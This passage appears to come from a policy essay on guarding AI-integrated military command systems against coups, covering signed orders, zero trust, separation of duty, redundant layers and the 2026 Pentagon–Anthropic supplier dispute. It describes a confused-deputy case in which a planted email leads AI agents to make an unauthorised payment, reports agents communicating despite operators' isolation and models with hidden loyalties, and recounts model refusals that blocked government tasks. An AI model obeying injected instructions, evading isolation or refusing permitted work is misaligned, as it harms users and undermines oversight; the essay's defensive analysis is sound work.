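The exercises would give rough values for *d* and *s*, but could not determine how likely a war is or how much worse it would be to lose the country to a general than to a neighbour. A state with stable institutions and a powerful enemy has reason to accept more integration than one with weak neighbours and a history of coups. Talmadge finds that regimes tend to choose this way, but based on threats to their own hold on power. A leader planning a takeover would judge the risks of integration very differently from the citizens.

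## The view that the division can be built into the software

A military could let its functions share data and still require a separate consent for each target, strike and release of munitions, if engineers can build software that separates access to data from authority to act. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked on the similar problem of letting many people use one system without letting any of them misuse all of it. They had fraud, spies and careless users in mind, not coups, so their methods need some adapting for an armed force.

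Five designs look possible. Each function can check for itself who authorised an order. Engineers can separate the software that produces the picture from the software that sends out tasks. Data can stay with the offices that collected it. Several people can share the administrator's job. A force can also run more than one layer. A military can use several of these designs at once, and most of them depend on the others.

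### Checking who is behind an order

Suppose the layer sends the strike system the missile truck from the earlier example as a target. If the strike system checks only that the message came through the layer, whoever administers the layer can send it any target. The strike system could instead check that an officer authorized to approve targets has approved this one.

The principle behind this is complete mediation, which says that a system should check every request for every resource against the authority of whoever made it. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the true source of a request. It also shouldn't rely on an earlier check, because the authority may have been withdrawn since then.

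Digital signatures can identify the source of an order. Each officer has a secret number, the private key, usually stored on a smart card, and the strike system stores a matching public key. The card uses the private key to calculate a signature from the text of the order. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but nobody can produce it without the card. If an administrator changes one digit of the coordinates in transit, the signature no longer matches. The layer can still delay or lose an order, but its administrator can't forge one.

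Without such a check, a function is open to a failure that computer scientists call the confused deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this happens among AI agents. An agent that lacks permission for an action sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator, which has the user's permission only to read, passes the request to a finance agent without including that restriction. The payment service checks the credential, finds it valid and makes the payment, because it cannot detect that the user never authorised the transaction. A depot that releases missiles to anyone with the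 layer's credential likewise cannot detect that a release was never authorised.

One officer's signature is not enough when an order passes through several people and systems. A commander may approve a plan, which a planner then breaks into tasks and an AI agent assigns to drones. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a chain of signed permissions for AI agents. An agent can pass on some of its authority, but never more than it has, and it signs whatever it passes on. The last system in the chain checks the whole chain every time and never accepts a stored result. An agent with authority to strike trucks on one road could not use that authority to send a drone against a building in the capital.

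In *AGENTCAP*, however, a central policy engine, the program that sets who may do what, signs the first permission in every chain. Whoever holds the engine's key can start a valid chain for any purpose. A force that wanted separate consents would have to give each function its own starting key, so that the strike commander decides whose approval counts for strikes and the depot commander does the same for munitions.

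The earlier illustration, with its invented numbers, shows what such checks could achieve. The layer's custodian complies with an illegitimate order with probability 0.3 and can then task all four functions. If two of the functions check orders independently, and their custodians are equally reliable, the plotter needs three consents:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

The risk falls by a factor of 11, although half the functions still carry out whatever the layer sends them. The reduction depends on which functions have checks. Nobody can use force without the strike function, so a plotter can't avoid a check there. But a plotter who already knows where the presidential palace is may not need surveillance, and in that case the probability is 0.09.

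Signatures also prove only who approved an order. An officer who sees a false position on the map will sign an order to attack the wrong building, and the order will pass every check.

### Whose signatures a weapon needs

Forethought's two proposals for autonomous weapons are different rules about whose signatures an order needs. Under the first, small groups of weapons each take orders from a different officer. Under the second, a large group acts together only on orders that several people have approved. Both proposals are weak if the layer's own software handles the approvals, but much stronger if every weapon verifies the signatures itself.

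Suppose a force has 100 armed drones, and each officer would independently obey a plotter with probability 0.3. If ten officers control ten drones each, the plotter gets 30 drones on average. The chance of getting all 100 is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, but the chance of getting at least one group is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Suppose instead that all 100 drones accept any order signed by three out of five officers. The plotter then gets either the whole force or nothing, and the chance of getting the whole force is about 16 percent. If all five officers have to sign, that chance falls to 0.24 percent.

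Small groups therefore protect a state well from a plotter who needs most of the force, but poorly from one who can succeed with ten drones if most of the others stay idle. Ten soldiers were enough in Ghana in 1981, so a plot that small is plausible. Small groups do leave loyal officers with weapons they can use to resist, as counterbalancing does, but they carry the same risk that the groups will fight each other.

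Joint approval avoids that risk but is slower. It is also more fragile, because an enemy can disable every drone by killing or cutting off three of the five officers.

Forethought suggests that a court could veto unlawful orders, but this would also need careful design. If the weapons act unless they receive a veto, whoever runs the layer can block the veto. If the weapons instead wait for a signed clearance from the court, they will not act if that message is lost, which is safer at home but more dangerous in a war.

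More speculatively, Forethought considers a rule that no number of signatures could override. Fully autonomous weapons would work only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and other AI systems. Human soldiers would deal with any domestic insurrection. Forethought warns that such a rule could have dangerous edge cases. For instance, a drone has to determine which country it is in, and it may get its position from a signal that somebody else controls.

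### When the checks share one set of rules

The US government already has a policy, called zero trust, of not trusting a request merely because of where on the network it comes from. NIST, the US standards institute, set out the standard version in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). Traditional networks concentrated their defences at the edge and gave people who got inside access to a broad range of systems. NIST compares this to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area counts as trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint. Zero trust makes the area behind each checkpoint as small as possible by moving the checks closer to whatever they protect. In a strike system, the checks could move to the launcher or the weapon itself.

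But NIST's model also puts the decisions in one place, a policy engine that makes "the ultimate decision to grant access". A companion program carries out the decision, and enforcement points near each resource open or close the connection, so checks across the network apply the same rules. NIST acknowledges that any administrator who can configure those rules may be able to make unapproved changes. It recommends monitoring the engine and logging and auditing every change to its configuration. It also warns that an entire organisation could stop functioning if the engine becomes unreachable.

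A policy engine can itself become a recombination point and cancel out the benefit of independent checks. Suppose one engine governs access to the layer and to all four functions, and its administrator, who also complies with probability 0.3, can approve any request. The plotter can succeed either by obtaining the three consents described above or by persuading this administrator alone. The probability of success is 1 − (1 − 0.027) × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.32, slightly more than for a layer with no checks behind it.

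In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, was seeking a company to build a prototype of such a shared component, which would manage identities and access across the department. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, quotes the agency's description of it as "the critical first layer" of its zero trust architecture. One advantage of a common system is that the department could cancel a stolen card everywhere at once. But whoever issues the cards might be able to make one in a real officer's name, even if each function kept its own list of approved officers.

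Outsiders may also get into shared systems. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, covers a reported data breach of Cloud One, the air force's common cloud platform. Experts took the breach as a sign that what zero trust requires keeps changing.

Independent checks would matter most on weapons, and the Pentagon started work there late. *Zero Trust Sprint Update*, by its zero trust chief, Resnick (2025), set out a plan to cover the information technology on all unclassified and secret networks before the end of fiscal 2027, but listed guidance for weapons systems as still to come. A year later, *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that defence leaders were still working to secure legacy hardware.

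Part of the difficulty is technical. The trade publication MeriTalk describes separate Pentagon guidance for operational technology, the equipment that controls physical things, including parts of weapon systems. Much of this equipment is old, and its operators care most about keeping it available. That priority is reasonable, because a ship whose interceptors fail to launch may not get a second try, unlike a bank customer whose payment fails.

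A drone without a radio link can still verify signatures with keys it has on board, but it can't receive notice that headquarters dismissed the officer who signed an hour ago. Permissions that expire after a few hours would limit the damage, but a unit cut off for longer would lose the use of its weapons.

The money and staff required are harder to estimate. In 2025 NIST published a guide to 19 zero trust systems that it had built with 24 collaborators from commercially available technology, so the components are available, at least for ordinary organisations. Yet GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed federal guidance in their zero trust plans. Officials cited limited staff and funding among their reasons, and the military would also have to retrofit missiles, which these agencies do not have.

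### Separating the picture from the orders

Fusion and tasking can run as separate systems under separate administrators. The fusion system would send its picture to everyone who needs it but could not send orders. Engineers can enforce this in hardware, with a link that carries data in only one direction. The tasking system would receive the picture and send orders, but its administrator could not change what other people see.

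Nobody could then both invent a target and order a strike on it. If the tasking administrator sent drones against the parliament, the map would still identify the building as the parliament, and anyone who looked could see what the drones were about to attack.

How much this helps depends on whether the plotter needs the fused picture. A plotter who wants to hunt down a few hundred opponents across a country needs surveillance to find them, and so has to win over both administrators. The chance of that in the running example is 0.09. A plotter who wants to seize the palace, the parliament and the television station can easily find out where they are and needs only the tasking system, so the chance is still 0.3. Separating fusion from tasking is therefore probably more useful against repression after a takeover than against the coup itself.

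The fusion administrator could still mislead honest officers into giving a wrong order, as in the example where a changed setting moved a target by 15 m.

Complete separation is also hard to achieve. When a fusion system's estimate of a position is uncertain, the system should be able to request another observation, but a request to move a drone is close to an order. The designer could restrict such requests to a fixed form containing only a place, a time and a type of sensor, and let the drone's commander decline them. Ranking weapons is another borderline case. The ranking is only a recommendation, so it could stay with the fusion software, but an officer in a hurry will often take the top option.

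If AI agents run both systems, cutting the official link between them may not be enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents have communicated with each other even when their operators meant to isolate them.

The main drawback of this design is that it would be slower, because it would restore a handover that MSS removed. Staff would not have to copy targets by hand again, since a signed message could send a target across in a fraction of a second. Most of the delay would be the time the person on the other side takes to consider the target.

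### Leaving data with its owners

The administrator of a pooled database has access to every function's data. The alternative is to leave the data with the offices that collected it and let other people send questions. A planner might ask whether an air base has enough fuel for six aircraft to fly 400 km, and the base's system would answer yes or no without revealing how much fuel there is. The base can see who is asking, limit what it answers or stop answering.

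Signatures could also prevent an administrator from shifting a target's estimated position by changing a sensor's variance. If each sensor's owner signs its reading and its variance, anyone who receives them can repeat the calculation and get the original estimate. The administrator could still leave out a report but could not alter it. A dishonest owner could sign a false reading, but that would corrupt only one source among many.

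The owners' control is weaker than it looks, because answers can reveal more in combination than separately. If a command reports 40 missiles in its region and a total of 34 at all of its bases except one, the remaining base has six, even if its commander refused to give a number. A patient user could reconstruct much of a database this way. People also save the answers they get, and a large enough collection of saved answers is itself a pooled database with a different administrator.

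Fusion also becomes harder. Suppose two headquarters each report the truck at 1,000 m with a variance of 100, and both got the position from the same radar. Software that treats the reports as independent will combine them into an estimate with a variance of 50. The true variance is still 100, because there was only one measurement. An engineer with all the raw data could spot the duplication, but if the owners share only their conclusions, they have to attach a record of where each one came from.

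Querying data owners directly instead of keeping copies can also make the system less reliable. If each of the 179 data sources behind US Central Command's version of MSS responds 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them will respond only about 84 percent of the time. Most questions need far fewer sources, but a commander in a battle may still prefer a slightly old copy to no answer. Querying the owner doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. At Minab, the mistake was in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own entry for the school, so a direct query would have returned the same error.

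### Splitting the administrator's job

Companies have a similar problem with any employee who can both order goods and pay for them. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial computer systems should enforce separation of duty, an old bookkeeping rule. One person approves a purchase, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment, so a thief needs accomplices. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change important data only through approved programs, and whoever approves a program may not run it.

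Engineers could apply the same rule to the layer. An administrator could draft a change to an access right, but it would take effect only after an official in a different office signed it. One person would write an update and another would install it. If each of the two people has a 0.3 probability of complying with an illegitimate request, and they decide independently, the probability of a harmful change is 0.09.

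Security engineers call the general idea separation of privilege. The computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. If a mechanism needs two keys, different organisations can keep them in different places, so a single theft or betrayal is not enough to open it. The military already applies this principle to nuclear weapons, which can be fired only if two people give the correct command.

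Separation of duty can also work in practice. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a product that many businesses used to protect financial transactions. It enforced separation of duty, even though it met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US government's criteria for secure computers. They also discuss dynamic separation of duty, in which what a person may do depends on what they have already done. For example, any clerk may draft or approve a payment, but nobody may do both for the same payment. A small headquarters could apply the same rule to changes to the layer's settings without hiring two sets of administrators.

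The rule offers much less protection against someone who appoints both officials. In the earlier calculation, a president who could try up to three people in a post had a 0.657 chance of finding one who complied. The chance of filling both posts with people who comply is 0.657², or about 0.43.

Clark and Wilson's model also depends on the approved programs being sound, but military software keeps changing. Someone has to approve the programs again after each update, and reviewers who get constant updates may start to approve them without reading them.

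Requiring two people to approve changes also causes delays. If bad weather makes an algorithm unreliable at night, a technician who might be able to fix the settings in ten minutes would first have to wake a colleague. Organisations usually add an emergency procedure that lets one person act alone, but a plotter could use it by declaring an emergency. It would be safer to let one person switch a feature off but require two people for any change that gives someone more access or power. Even then, a plotter could blind loyal forces by switching off their sensors.

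A fully automated process is replacing the paper form that Pentagon personnel used for decades to request access to mission-critical systems, according to *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026), an announcement from the Department of War's chief information officer. Software can enforce a rule requiring two approvals more reliably than paper can. But whoever administers the new process might be able to change the required approvals for every system at once.

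AI agents now do some administrative work. NIST warns that an agent may need less proof of identity than a human administrator, for example a single stored key where a person would need several forms of identification. An attacker could also trick the agent into granting access. The same trick might work on two agents that run on the same model, so splitting a duty between them could add very little protection.

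### More than one layer

A force could run two layers, each with its own supplier, servers and administrators. The effect depends on what the weapons do with their orders. If a weapon acts only when both layers confirm an order, the plotter has to win over both custodians:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

If each layer can command everything, either custodian is enough:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

With this arrangement, the extra layer makes the force easier to capture than it was with only one.

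Commanders still have good reason to want it, because the force can keep fighting when one layer breaks down. The table is based on the assumption that each layer is out of action 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that a plotter gains the whole force | Share of the time when nobody can command it |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.30 | 5% |
| Two layers, both must agree | 0.09 | 9.8% |
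| Two layers, either is enough | 0.51 | 0.3% |
| Three layers, any two must agree | 0.22 | 0.7% |

Three layers with a two-out-of-three rule are better than one layer on both measures, but they reduce the plotter's chance only from 0.30 to 0.22, and the state has to pay for three layers. The state could instead give each of two layers half of the force. A plotter then has a 0.09 chance of getting the whole force and a 0.51 chance of getting at least half, which may be enough.

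Efforts to prevent outages can accidentally produce the worst of these arrangements. NIST suggests replicating policy enforcement in several locations so that one failure doesn't stop everything, which is sensible for an office network. But in an armed force, if each copy had a local administrator who could approve orders for the whole force, every new copy would give a plotter another person to try to win over.

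The figure of 0.09 assumes that the two layers have nothing important in common. If they use the same identity service, cloud or AI model, whoever controls it may control both layers.

Two layers will sometimes disagree even when no one has tampered with them. One might put the truck at 1,016 m and the other at 1,012 m, so a weapon that compares them needs a tolerance. A tolerance of 10 m would catch an administrator who shifted one of the positions to 1,001 m, but a tolerance of 20 m would not. A tighter tolerance also blocks more legitimate strikes.

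Building MSS took seven years, and a truly independent second layer could reuse little of that work. A second layer would also go against the direction of Pentagon policy. Harper (2026) reports in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* that DISA's head, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, argues the military can't move at the speed it needs without a standardised architecture.

### Who can remove the division

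The most serious objection to the whole approach is that all five designs consist largely of software, which someone always has the power to change. An administrator who can install updates could delete the signature check from the strike system, and a president could order the ministry to do it. The division would then last only as long as the people in charge wanted it, and would disappear just when the state needed it.

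Engineers can answer that they can also divide the power to change the software. A weapon could reject any update without signatures from, say, the manufacturer, the unit that operates it and an outside inspector. That rule is software too, so the designer has to control who may change the rule, and then who may change that control. Hardware can end this regress. If a chip holds keys that nobody can rewrite remotely, a plotter has to send technicians to every weapon. That might take one night for 100 drones in one hangar, but 10,000 drones at dozens of bases would require many people, some of whom might reveal the plot.

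Outsiders could also watch for changes. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model right after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking that it still matches. The same method would work for the layer's code, and a legislature or a court could hold one of the copies. But every legitimate update also changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to be able to tell a routine correction from the removal of a safeguard.

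Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. It replies that removing some of them requires another party's cooperation, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Leaders will also find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that imposes little burden, which favours checks that take a fraction of a second over approvals that take an hour. Finally, many potential plotters may be opportunists, who would use an easy opening but would not work for months to create one.

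The reply is more convincing for coups than for executive takeovers. A colonel who needs three offices to sign an update has to recruit accomplices in each, and every approach risks exposure. If each official has a 0.3 chance of agreeing, a number invented for illustration, the colonel's chance of success is 0.3³, or 0.027. A president can propose the update openly as a wartime efficiency measure and replace the officials who object. With three candidates for each post, the chance of finding one who agrees is 0.657, and the chance of doing so for all three posts is about 0.28.

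Even a president would have to do this in advance, though. Legislators, judges and officers have time to notice and object if removing the checks takes new rules, several dismissals and months of work on thousands of weapons. They would have no such warning if one administrator could remove the checks with an update the night before.

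## Can the supplier of one function still refuse?

A president can order officials to remove safeguards from the government's own software, but cannot order a private company in the same way. That independence could help a supplier protect safeguards, but if whoever runs the layer can give the same work to another company, a supplier that refuses may lose its contract and change little else. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is the best test so far.

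### What Anthropic could withhold

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude ran the language features of MSS, so Anthropic supplied one component of the chain from sensor to strike rather than a whole function.

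Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not access, alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. An installed model does not change until a newly trained one replaces it.

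Anthropic could therefore refuse to sign a contract or supply the next model, but it could not take back the current one or find out whether the military was keeping to the terms.

### From a contract term to a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include language similar to "all lawful uses".

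Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk and do without it, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

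Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

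Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The refusal did not interrupt the military's use of Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover, and Hegseth said in his announcement that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months.

### Why each side held its position

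The Pentagon's main argument is about who should set the limits on military force. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". On this view, elected leaders and the law set those limits, and a supplier that adds its own makes a decision that voters never entrusted to it.

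Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave practical reasons too. He wrote that the company could change a model's behaviour in ways the military might not detect. He also said Anthropic had offered, at a December 2025 meeting, to allow exceptions to one of its limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time, which could be unworkable in combat. His last reason was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working.

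Thayer (2026), writing from outside government, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and confirmed that it had no objection to the one Michael cited.

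Amodei also had a political reason. In an essay published in January 2026, he called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This is close to the concern about an executive takeover. A leader planning one would find mass surveillance of citizens very useful, and might first change the law to permit it.

### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon acted under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Lin blocked the government's measures in March, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the designation under the second law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court did not want judges to manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

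On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

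The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

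Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off-switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May, saying that everyone knows the military will need a different model in three months, as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The two courts thus looked at different parts of the supplier's power, with Lin stressing that Anthropic had no access to the installed model and the majority stressing that the military would soon need its successor.

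Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

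Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's place in MSS. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her injunction never required the Pentagon to use Claude. The litigation is about how much a government may punish a supplier that refuses. That matters for a partition because a supplier that expects to lose only one contract is more likely to refuse than one that expects to lose all its business with military contractors.

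### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Accounts of the switch differ, and the people who gave the most confident ones had an interest in its success.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Tech Times | The Pentagon is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems |
| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90 percent of the move is complete, MSS moved "months ago", and the rest will follow by the end of the month |
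| Around the end of September | People who spoke to the BBC | Claude is still in use |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar of Palantir | The Pentagon has already replaced Claude, with no operational impact |

The June account comes from *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026), and Michael's comes from *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael and the BBC's sources contradict each other only if those sources meant MSS. By Michael's figure, a tenth of the work still had to move in September, so Claude could have been running elsewhere in the department. That figure also means the Pentagon missed its 180-day deadline of around 1 September, although Lin's injunction had suspended some of the orders in the meantime.

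Michael, who had written the memo that justified dropping Claude, now said the transition had "been great". He reported that MSS users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, and Sankar credited that ability with driving the company's commercial growth. Neither man published measurements from before and after the switch.

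Sankar may well be right that operations did not suffer. But if Claude was an add-on, as Defense One describes it, losing it would have had little effect on strikes anyway. The case would then show only that the Pentagon can replace a convenient component, not a supplier without whom no missile could fly.

The next replacement should be quicker. In February the Pentagon depended on one company's model for this work and had to test others and bring them onto its classified networks. By October, Stan reports, it was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers choose among them. If one of these companies refused, the others' models would already be available. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so Nvidia has no practical way to withdraw a copy that the military has installed.

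Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any company can fall behind its rivals. That is a sound reason to have several suppliers. The dispute also pushed the military towards smaller companies. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, found that generals were calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees, and asking how they could move faster. The refusal therefore helped create a market in which the next refusal will probably have less effect.

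### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

Google supplied AI to Project Maven in its early days. In 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war", as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) recounts. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

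The Pentagon had months to find other suppliers, and the project grew into MSS. Google's refusal did not last, and its models are now among those that have replaced Claude. A company's consent depends on its managers, staff and market, all of which can change within a few years. A partition that relies on one company's principles may therefore fail without anyone plotting to undo it.

Microsoft could cut off a military customer itself because its services ran on its own servers, which Anthropic could not do with a model installed on military systems. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's data, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

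But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it what the unit was doing. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article, before Microsoft made its decision, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft did cut off the service, but a customer with a few weeks' warning and another provider could prepare for that.

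### Several suppliers for each function

A plotter who can choose among interchangeable suppliers has the same advantage as a president who can try up to three people in each post. Suppose that each of the four functions has three suppliers, any of which can do the whole job, and that each supplier independently complies with the same invented probability of 0.3. The chance that at least one complies is again 0.657 for a single function. For all four functions, it is 0.657⁴, or about 0.186, compared with 0.0081 when each function has only one supplier. The extra suppliers make the plotter about 23 times more likely to succeed, even though each supplier is as likely to refuse as before.

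Replacing a model can also attract much less notice than replacing an official, because a dismissed official is a witness with a grievance. If suppliers can't see how the military uses their models, as Anthropic could not, a plotter could try the same request on each installed model and keep the one that complies, without any supplier knowing that its model had refused.

Using several suppliers does protect against a disloyal model. Suppose each company's model has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty, again independently. If one company's model pilots every drone, there is a 5 percent chance that the whole fleet is compromised. If three companies' models each pilot a third of the fleet, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. There is a 14 percent chance that at least a third of the fleet is compromised, but the other drones might still be able to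 resist the compromised ones.

So having several suppliers limits the harm a bad one can do, but also reduces the power of a good one. Which effect is larger depends on whether the suppliers can replace one another or have to agree.

| Suppliers for each function | Chance that one function complies | Chance that all four comply |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.300 | 0.0081 |
| Two, either is enough | 0.510 | 0.068 |
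| Three, any one is enough | 0.657 | 0.186 |
| Five, any one is enough | 0.832 | 0.479 |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.216 | 0.0022 |

Under the rule in the last row, a function keeps working if one supplier fails or withdraws, and the plotter does worse than with a single supplier. The military would have to run every important request through at least two models and act only if both accepted it, which costs more and takes longer. Sankar describes an arrangement without this check, in which whoever builds an application picks its model.

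A state could also make sure that the supplier of at least one function has no ready substitute. If three functions have three interchangeable suppliers each and the fourth has only one, the plotter's chance falls from 0.186 to 0.657³ × 0.3, or about 0.085. But the military would then depend on that one company in wartime, which is what the Pentagon objected to.

### If suppliers watch each other

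The figure of 0.186 assumes that suppliers decide independently. If the three suppliers of a function always made the same decision, they would be equivalent to a single supplier, and the chance would return to 0.0081. There was some solidarity in the Anthropic case. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, but they did so in a personal capacity, and their employers took the work.

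Punishing one supplier may push the others towards compliance. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chilling effect on professional debate. If the government's response to Anthropic raised every supplier's chance of complying from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance that a plotter could fill all four functions would rise from 0.186 to about 0.59. Nobody has measured this effect, and legal briefs are weak evidence of how companies would behave, but no company has a reason to want such a label.

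### A contract dispute is not a coup

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is weak evidence of how many suppliers would comply with an openly illegal order, because the Pentagon asked only for permission to use Claude lawfully. A company that has agreed to "all lawful uses" can consistently refuse to help arrest a legislature, and OpenAI or Google might do so even though they accepted terms that Anthropic would not. In an executive takeover, however, the order may come with a legal opinion that calls it lawful, and then it matters much more whether the supplier agreed to all lawful uses.

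A coup also leaves less time to replace a supplier. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, but a coup can succeed or fail within days, and Powell and Thyne count one as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. A refusal that disabled targeting for three weeks could therefore defeat a coup even if a new supplier was ready in the fourth week.

To stop a coup, a supplier's refusal would have to take effect at once. Anthropic's refusal could not, because the military already had a working model. An ordinary arms manufacturer's refusal would also come too late, since the missiles already in the depots would outlast a short coup. Microsoft could have cut off a plotter immediately, but only if it knew about the plot and the plotter had no other provider. The fastest refusal would come from the model itself. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests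 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A model trained to refuse orders to seize a parliament could likewise refuse them even if no one at the company had noticed the plot, but this would help little if the administrator could switch to a model without that training.

In a takeover that lasts years, the government has time to replace almost any supplier, so a refusal may be useful mainly as a warning. Anthropic's refusal did not keep its limits in force at the Pentagon, but it made the government's demand public, and 149 former judges, retired senior officers and civil liberties groups filed briefs on its side. They would have had nothing to respond to if the company had quietly declined to renew its contract.

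## What the holder of the layer can do alone

A supplier that refuses can withhold only its own product, but the holder of the layer, whoever has administrative control of it, can affect every function connected to it. In the missile truck example, the holder could hide the truck's position from the battery that would fire on it, give the battery a false position, or order the battery to fire. These powers to withhold, to shape what others see, and to command depend on other people to very different degrees. Recent wars provide some evidence about the first two, while the most useful evidence about command comes from failed coups.

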